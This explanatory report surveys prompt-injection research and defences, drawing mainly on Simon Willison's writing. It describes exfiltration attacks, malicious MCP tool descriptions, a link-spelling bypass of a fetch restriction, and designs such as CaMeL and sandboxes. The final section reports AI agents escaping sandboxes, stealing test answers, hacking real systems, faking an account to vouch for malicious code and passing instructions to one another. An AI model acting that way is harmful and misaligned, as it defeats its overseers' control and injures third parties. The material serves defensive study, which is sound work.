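| Images | ChatGPT (Apr 2023), Google Bard (Nov 2023), Writer.com (Dec 2023), NotebookLM (Apr 2024), GitHub Copilot Chat (Jun 2024), Google AI Studio (Aug 2024), Mistral Le Chat (Oct 2024), Claude for iOS (Dec 2024), GitLab Duo (May 2025), Microsoft 365 Copilot (Jun 2025), Salesforce AgentForce (Sep 2025), Google Antigravity (Nov 2025), Superhuman (Jan 2026), Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May 2026) |
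| Links the user clicks | Amazon Q (Jan 2024), Microsoft Copilot (Aug 2024), Slack AI (Aug 2024) |
| Web requests by the agent | ChatGPT plugins (May 2023), ChatGPT Operator (Feb 2025), Cursor with Jira (Aug 2025), Notion (Sep 2025), Perplexity Comet and Fellou (Oct 2025), Google Antigravity (Nov 2025), Claude (Jul 2026) |
| Posts the attacker can read | MCP servers from GitHub (May 2025), Atlassian (Jun 2025) and Supabase (Jul 2025) |
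| File uploads | Claude Cowork (Jan 2026) |

Vendors usually responded by limiting which sites the product could contact, but researchers often found an approved site that anyone could use. Bard could load images from any Google address, including a service where the public can host scripts. Superhuman, an email program, allowed connections to the address of Google Forms. Salesforce had approved a domain and then let it expire, so the researchers bought it. Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's servers, so an attacker could have it upload the victim's files to the attacker's account there. This was still happening in August 2026, when jmason.ie (2026) passed on journalist Dan Goodin's report that the firm Varonis had got data past Copilot's list of approved sites.

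Most vendors fixed the reported hole promptly. However, OpenAI took eight months to start fixing ChatGPT's image leak, according to Willison, and Writer.com at first said its leak was not a security issue.

Nearly every entry in the table is a researcher's demonstration, run on test data or the researcher's own account. These demonstrations prove that the products could leak data, but not that anyone lost any. In September 2025 Willison told the Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. That summer he had predicted a major breach within six months, according to the description of a podcast he recorded, but in May 2026 he wrote that the big disaster still hadn't come. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, since the EchoLeak researchers got Copilot to avoid mentioning their email. Criminals may also have easier ways to steal.

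The clearest real attack in Willison's posts is on Cline, a coding agent whose developers had Claude sort the issues on their GitHub repository. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title could make Claude run commands, which an attacker could use to get the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline. He reported it, but Cline's developers were slow to respond. An anonymous attacker then published a version that installed OpenClaw, a personal agent, on users' machines but did nothing worse, as Willison recounts in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*.

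In the Cline case, the job that sorted issues had no important secrets of its own, so someone checking its agent against the trifecta's three conditions could have judged it safe. But Khan's method was to plant files in a cache shared with a second job that did have important secrets.

### The objection to MCP

*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025), published in April, sets out his case against MCP. The protocol encourages people to install servers from different sources and use them together. Each server may be harmless alone, but combining one that reads private files, one that fetches web pages and one that sends messages completes the trifecta. To notice this, a user has to understand exfiltration and work out what the tools could do together. Willison told the August meetup that it is unreasonable to outsource such critical security decisions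 to users.

His example was another Invariant Labs demonstration. A user connects a WhatsApp server and a second server that offers a fact of the day. After the user has approved it, the second server changes its tool's description, which the model reads but the user normally doesn't see. The new description directs the model to send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number with the message history attached. The program asks for confirmation, but a long run of spaces pushes the stolen text off the screen.

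A program can prevent that trick by warning users when a description changes. Willison thought the deeper problem would remain, because a stranger could put similar instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message. He acknowledged that any software has the same weakness if it gives a model tools and lets it read untrusted text, so the objection to MCP is mainly about who has to manage the risk.

Avoiding bad combinations doesn't help when one server meets all three conditions, as GitHub's did. Supabase, a database company, had a server that could read private tables and customers' support messages, and could write replies that those customers would see. Supabase recommended a read-only setting. Willison agreed that this removes the server's means of sending data out, but he wanted much plainer warnings. When researchers showed that a support ticket could make the Cursor code editor leak a secret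 key, Cursor advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content. Willison thought this advice was hard to follow, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

### Browser agents

A browser agent clicks and types in a web browser on the user's behalf. It can meet all three conditions once the user logs in to any site, because it can read the user's accounts, it can read pages written by strangers, and it sends data out when it opens a page.

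On 25 August 2025, after the browser company Brave showed that a Reddit post could lead Perplexity's Comet to a user's email, Willison wrote that he strongly expected the whole concept of browser agents to be "fatally flawed". The next day Anthropic announced a Chrome extension for Claude. In Anthropic's own tests of 123 attacks on the unsupervised agent, 23.6% succeeded, and new defences cut that to 11.2%. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited the company for discussing the risk so openly, but he still called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate (*8 posts tagged “browser-agents”*).

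OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October, and Willison complained that the launch said too little about prompt injection. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, posted a long reply that called the problem unsolved and described the company's defences. Willison liked a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins, since this keeps most of the private data out of its reach. He was less convinced by "Watch Mode", which should pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. When he tested it on GitHub and a bank's site, Atlas kept working after he switched to another program.

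Two months later, a browser agent solved a problem for Willison for the first time. He had forgotten where he had set a rule for his website and disliked searching the control panel of Cloudflare, which handles the site's traffic. Claude in Chrome found the setting in 1 minute 45 seconds. Willison called this a very positive experience, but said he had watched the agent "like a hawk" and remained deeply sceptical of browser agents.

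These positions are consistent, because he had doubted both the safety and the usefulness of browser agents, and only his doubt about their usefulness had weakened. The job also carried less risk than most, since Claude was working in Cloudflare's own control panel, where strangers have few places to leave text. Asking Claude to summarise Reddit while it was logged in to email would have been a much harder test.

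### Closing the way out

Willison usually recommends removing the external communication, because an assistant that can't read private data or outside text is of little use. Anthropic's web fetch tool shows how a vendor can do this without cutting off the web. An attacker typically wants the model to visit an address it has built to contain the stolen data. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, it let Claude visit only addresses that already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message, a search result or a page Claude had fetched. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so it holds however persuasive the injection is.

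In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had got around the rule. Paul built a website that, when Claude visited, displayed a claim that the site needed the user's name, along with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page with another set of links. Claude spelled out the name by following one link per letter, and Paul's server recorded which links it followed. A ten-letter name takes ten requests. Paul also got the user's home city and employer.

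Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem itself, paid him no bounty, and stopped Claude from following links inside pages it had fetched. The permission he exploited had been in Anthropic's documentation from the start. Willison had quoted it the previous September, but he worried about a different part of the rule, because developers often paste untrusted text into what counts as the user's message. The control worked as written, but neither Willison nor the public documentation had described what the rule allowed. The fix also makes Claude less useful for web research, since following links is a large part of that work.

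OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI said the mode doesn't stop injections from reaching the model or distorting its answers. Willison thought it looked really good because it directly restricts how data can leave, without relying on an AI model to decide what to allow. He also inferred that ChatGPT without it lacks robust protection against a determined attacker.

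Stuckey wrote that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone", since users lose some functionality, and recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle. How much they lose depends on the task. An assistant that summarises files can do most of its work without outside requests, but one that answers email has to send messages.

### What the trifecta leaves out

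A developer can use the trifecta to check whether a theft is possible, but not to estimate how likely it is. In June 2025 Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily trick" an agent that meets all three conditions. "Easily" now looks too strong for the best models, given that nobody got the email assistant Fiu to reveal its secrets.

The trifecta also covers only data theft, as Willison himself has said. It doesn't cover an agent that deletes files or buys the wrong thing on a stranger's instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tried to fill this gap. Until models can reliably detect injections, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (for example, by deleting a file) or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision,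 such as a person approving its actions.

Meta applied the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or have it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. Meta warned that the human check can fail if the person approves drafts without reading them.

Willison called the rule the best practical advice available. Then he noticed that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state. That pair can cause harm even without access to private data, and an exception for it would complicate the rule. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to those systems can change only things that don't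 matter, for example inside a sandbox. Meta also relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

Under Ayzenberg's reply, the rule holds only if the developer correctly judges which systems matter. The reply also addresses only risks to the agent's own user. An agent with no sensitive access could still send spam to strangers, and Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule doesn't cover. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger's commentary, asks whether "state" includes the agent's internal state. If it doesn't, an attacker could make an agent save a note in its memory during one session and act on it in the next, when it has different powers.

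The blogger also found Meta's name more down to earth than "lethal trifecta". A reader on a forum about AI risk objected that nothing here is lethal, and that the word suggested someone who had never considered the dangers of much more powerful AI. The criticism of the word is fair, since leaked emails rarely lead to deaths, but it doesn't affect the argument about the three conditions.

### Who took it up

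The phrase spread quickly. DevClass quoted it in its report on the GitHub case, *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. In September 2025 the Economist used it in two articles within a week, once in a headline, though Willison had spoken to the writer of the first. Meta names the trifecta as an inspiration for its rule. When Anthropic published its August 2026 test results for Claude Code, Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product, joked that the company should have titled the post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

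Other resemblances are weaker evidence of influence. Google's Chromium browser project has had a "Rule Of 2" since 2019 against combining all three of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison posted it in August 2025 after a reader pointed out the similarity, and Meta credits it alongside his work. In January 2025, months before he used the phrase "lethal trifecta", a Google DeepMind team published a diagram of an agent with access to private data reading an attacker's text and sending the data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks the route for sending data out, as Willison recommends, but the OpenAI description he quotes doesn't mention the trifecta, and security engineers could have reached the same design without him.

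## Defences by design: separated models, sandboxes and limited permissions

Willison recommends assuming that injections will succeed, but an email assistant still has to read text from strangers. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection* (April 2023), he proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code, which he called the controller, passes material between them.

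Suppose a user types: "Send Bob the budget file. His address is in my latest email."

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 now exists.
2. The privileged model asks for Bob's address from $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
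3. The privileged model asks to send the budget file to $VAR2. The controller fills in the address and sends the file.

If the email also contains a command to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can't forward anything, and the privileged model never sees the command. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answers only when the controller can check them against a fixed list, such as whether a message is spam.

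Willison told readers that the solution was pretty bad because it makes an assistant much harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the user through a summary that the quarantined model writes.

### CaMeL

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, identified a more serious weakness. The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. In the budget example, an attacker could send an email saying that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model would return that address and the controller would send the attacker the file, with every step following the privileged model's plan.

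The team's own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and also records where every value came from. Given the same request, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. For example, the budget file comes from the user's drive, and only the finance team may read it. The address comes from a stranger's email, and anything the program computes from the address inherits that label.

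Before the program calls a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which is also ordinary code. A policy for sending files might require that the recipient already has permission to read the file. The attacker doesn't, so CaMeL blocks the message or asks the user. If the email had contained Bob's real address, and Bob worked in finance, CaMeL would have allowed the message without asking the user.

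Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging accounts. In the revised version of the paper, from June 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version, from March, reported 67%. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling in the median case.

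Seven percentage points is a modest loss for a guarantee of this kind, but the benchmark doesn't capture some of CaMeL's drawbacks. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and the guarantee is only as good as those policies. CaMeL also struggles when the steps depend on the untrusted text, as when a user says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", because the privileged model plans without reading the email. Like the Dual LLM pattern, it can't prevent a misleading summary.

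In April 2025 Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that relied on established security engineering rather than just adding more AI. His main worry was that users would tire of its approval requests and accept them all.

### One principle, six patterns

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from organisations including IBM, Microsoft, Google and ETH Zurich published *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The paper describes six designs, including the Dual LLM pattern. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

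In an example of the map-reduce pattern, a user asks an assistant to find this month's invoices in a folder and send them to the accounting department. A separate model call examines each file and may answer only yes or no. Ordinary code then sends the files marked yes to accounting. An attacker who has planted a file in the folder can get that file sent to accounting, but can't change the recipient or affect any other file. The pattern also prevents the assistant from doing jobs that involve comparing the files with each other.

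Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that a general-purpose agent could offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, so each of their design patterns makes the agent less flexible. The patterns are therefore a poor fit for coding agents, which users want to do almost anything a programmer can do at a computer.

### Living dangerously

A coding agent breaks the shared principle during ordinary work, because it reads documentation, bug reports and other people's code and then decides which commands to run. Vendors' first safeguard was to have the agent ask for permission before each risky step. Users can turn these requests off, and Willison often does.

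Willison's October 2025 talk *Living dangerously with Claude* argues both for and against running Claude Code without approval prompts. He said that it felt like a completely different product without them, because he could give it a hard problem and do something else. It once got a newly released text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware in about 40 minutes. But turning off the prompts also lets an attacker who injects instructions do anything on the computer that the user could do.

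He resolved the conflict by limiting what the agent can reach. His first choice is to run it in a sandbox on somebody else's computer, where a hijacked agent has little to steal or damage. On the user's own machine, he wants fixed limits on file access and, above all, on network access, so that the agent can't send stolen data out. When an agent needs credentials (passwords or access keys), he prefers ones that can't do much damage. In *Designing agentic loops* (2025), he describes giving an agent a key to a hosting account with a $5 spending limit.

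These limits also help when nobody is attacking. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that its Codex agent had deleted users' files. In *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who explained that this mostly happened when people gave Codex full access with no sandbox and the model deleted their home directory by mistake. The same month, users found that xAI's coding tool could upload the entire directory they ran it in to the company's servers. One reported that it had uploaded access keys, a password database, documents and photos. xAI disabled the feature and promised to delete the data. A sandbox containing only the project would have protected the users' other files in both cases.

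The drawback is inconvenience. Most software projects depend on packages from the internet, and every site a developer allows is another possible way out. Willison has kept looking for arrangements that people will tolerate. In *136 posts tagged “claude-code”*, Willison (2026) describes an "external sandbox" he worked on with the research lab Prime Radiant. Code written by the agent runs inside it, while the agent itself stays outside.

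### The case for auto mode

Anthropic took a different approach with auto mode, in which a classifier checks Claude Code's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The company made auto mode the default for most plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reviews the evidence. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, had told Willison on stage a month earlier that almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode.

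Anthropic first compared auto mode with human approval. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

People may click more carelessly in a paid study than on their own machines, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The result also casts doubt on other defences that use human approval. Meta's Rule of Two relies on it when an agent needs all three risky properties, and CaMeL can ask the user when a policy blocks a step. CaMeL asks about fewer things, though, which should leave people more attentive.

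Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which built 72 scenarios and kept them hidden from the company. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But attempts within a scenario resemble each other, and counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%. Either limit would have been remarkable in 2025, but they don't apply to an attacker who keeps revising one attack against one target, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke the earlier defences.

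Willison fully agreed that constant approval requests wear people down and that auto mode is a better answer, though he noted that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous actions. He wanted independent confirmation of the claims about injection. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's normal setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package, since nothing in the request would look unusual. He concluded that he should put more effort into running agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

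Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode about 80% of the time. Willison first called this a prompt injection, but corrected himself after a reader pointed out that Claude had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. He renamed it a "confused environment attack", because the agent was doing its own job in an environment the attacker had rigged.

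Given the correction, Rehberger's attack doesn't contradict the 720 failures, which came from a test of something else, but it does show that a model could resist every injected instruction and still run an attacker's code. A sandbox limits the damage either way, because its rules don't depend on why the code is running. Willison endorsed Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a container or similar sandbox, restrict and monitor them, and keep home directories and cloud credentials out of reach.

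### The Challenger forecast

On 8 January 2026, Willison published predictions he had made on the podcast Oxide and Friends, including that coding agent security was due a "Challenger disaster". The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but those flights had landed safely, and NASA had come to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

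Rehberger had applied Vaughan's idea to AI the month before. He argued that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, usually see no harm, and so relax their supervision. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wrote that this addressed his long-standing worry that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic harm and made headlines. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, from May 2026, he admitted that he too became more likely to trust a model at the wrong moment each time it wrote good code without his checking.

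"Disaster" is a loose term, but those posts suggest that an incident could fairly count as one only if a coding agent in ordinary use caused a loss large enough to make the news, through a risk its users had grown used to. The Cline attack in early 2026 did too little damage to qualify, although the attacker did exploit an agent that developers had trusted too far.

In April, Lenny's Newsletter said in its summary of an interview that Willison had called prompt injection an unsolved problem that would probably lead to a disaster like Challenger. No such disaster had happened by late November, when Willison (2026), in *Lenny's Podcast*, listed the topics of a new interview, including "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". The host, Rachitsky (2026), promised listeners in *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* an explanation of why Willison "now thinks prompt injection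 may be solved", something Willison had once thought impossible.

This is the largest change of mind in his four years of writing on the subject, although the wording is Rachitsky's and "may be" is tentative. The forecast was his second miss, after he predicted in the summer of 2025 that a major breach would happen within six months.

The reasoning behind it may have failed too, but that is harder to judge. Rehberger warns in his essay against mistaking the absence of a successful attack for robust security. One would expect a quiet year before a disaster of this kind, but also if models had become much harder to attack. If every quiet year counts as a warning, no number of them could count as evidence against the theory. Tests with determined attackers could distinguish between the two explanations, and by November the results looked far better for the vendors than they had a year earlier.

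### Trouble without an attacker

Most of the agent incidents that made headlines in 2026 involved no outside attacker. From July, Willison recorded so many cases of AI developers and testers accidentally attacking other organisations that he created a tag for them. The table lists five early cases reported in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026).

| Whose model or test | Made public | How the agent reached the internet | Outcome |
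|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | It broke out of its sandbox | It spent five days attacking Hugging Face and stole test answers |
| Anthropic | July | A misunderstanding with a testing partner left access on | Three incidents in 141,006 test runs, with real systems compromised |
| UK AI Security Institute | August | The institute had allowed access | 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, with no known harm |
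| OpenAI | August | A testing company's configuration error | The model attacked a real website whose domain matched that of a fictional target |
| Meta | August | A testing company's configuration error | The model broke into one company's systems |

In September Google confirmed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during a test in May. Google had known since July but decided not to tell the public because the model had done no harm and had stopped once it determined that the systems were real.

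The UK institute's 19 cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent misbehaves, because the institute had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and set the agents hacking challenges. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open source project and created a second account to vouch for it. Willison was less surprised by the agents' behaviour than by the fact that the institute had run them without network restrictions.

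Willison doesn't treat these incidents as fulfilling the Challenger forecast. They also fail the test of ordinary use, because they happened while companies were training or testing models with safeguards missing. They do resemble Challenger more closely than a prompt injection would in one respect, because nobody sabotaged the shuttle. It was lost after an organisation ran a dangerous process many times and its precautions fell behind.

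Willison offered a similar explanation for OpenAI's slowness to notice the breakout. Willison (2026) had assumed that OpenAI was testing a finished model, but a comment he reproduces in *10 posts tagged “openai-hugging-face-incident”* cites the company's statement that it had begun a training run. He reasoned that a company may train a model on thousands of tasks in parallel, so staff could easily miss a few agents behaving strangely. Developers also add much of a model's restraint at a later stage. He presented this as a guess and said he knew little about how such training works in practice.

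The incidents partly support Willison's advice on sandboxes and partly show its limits. In four of the five cases in the table, the agent had an open connection to the internet, so working network restrictions might well have prevented the harm. OpenAI did have a sandbox, but its model escaped through a previously unknown flaw in one of the few services the sandbox allowed it to contact. Willison concluded that the best models, with their guardrails off, will find a weakness if one exists. A sandbox enforces its rules the same way every time, but the programmers who write it can make mistakes.

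In an essay that Willison quoted in October, the cryptographer Matthew Green warned that personal agents could pass instructions to each other through email and shared documents. OpenAI's agents had done this through a shared store of software packages, even though they ran in separate sandboxes, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. OpenAI added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run immediately if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't.
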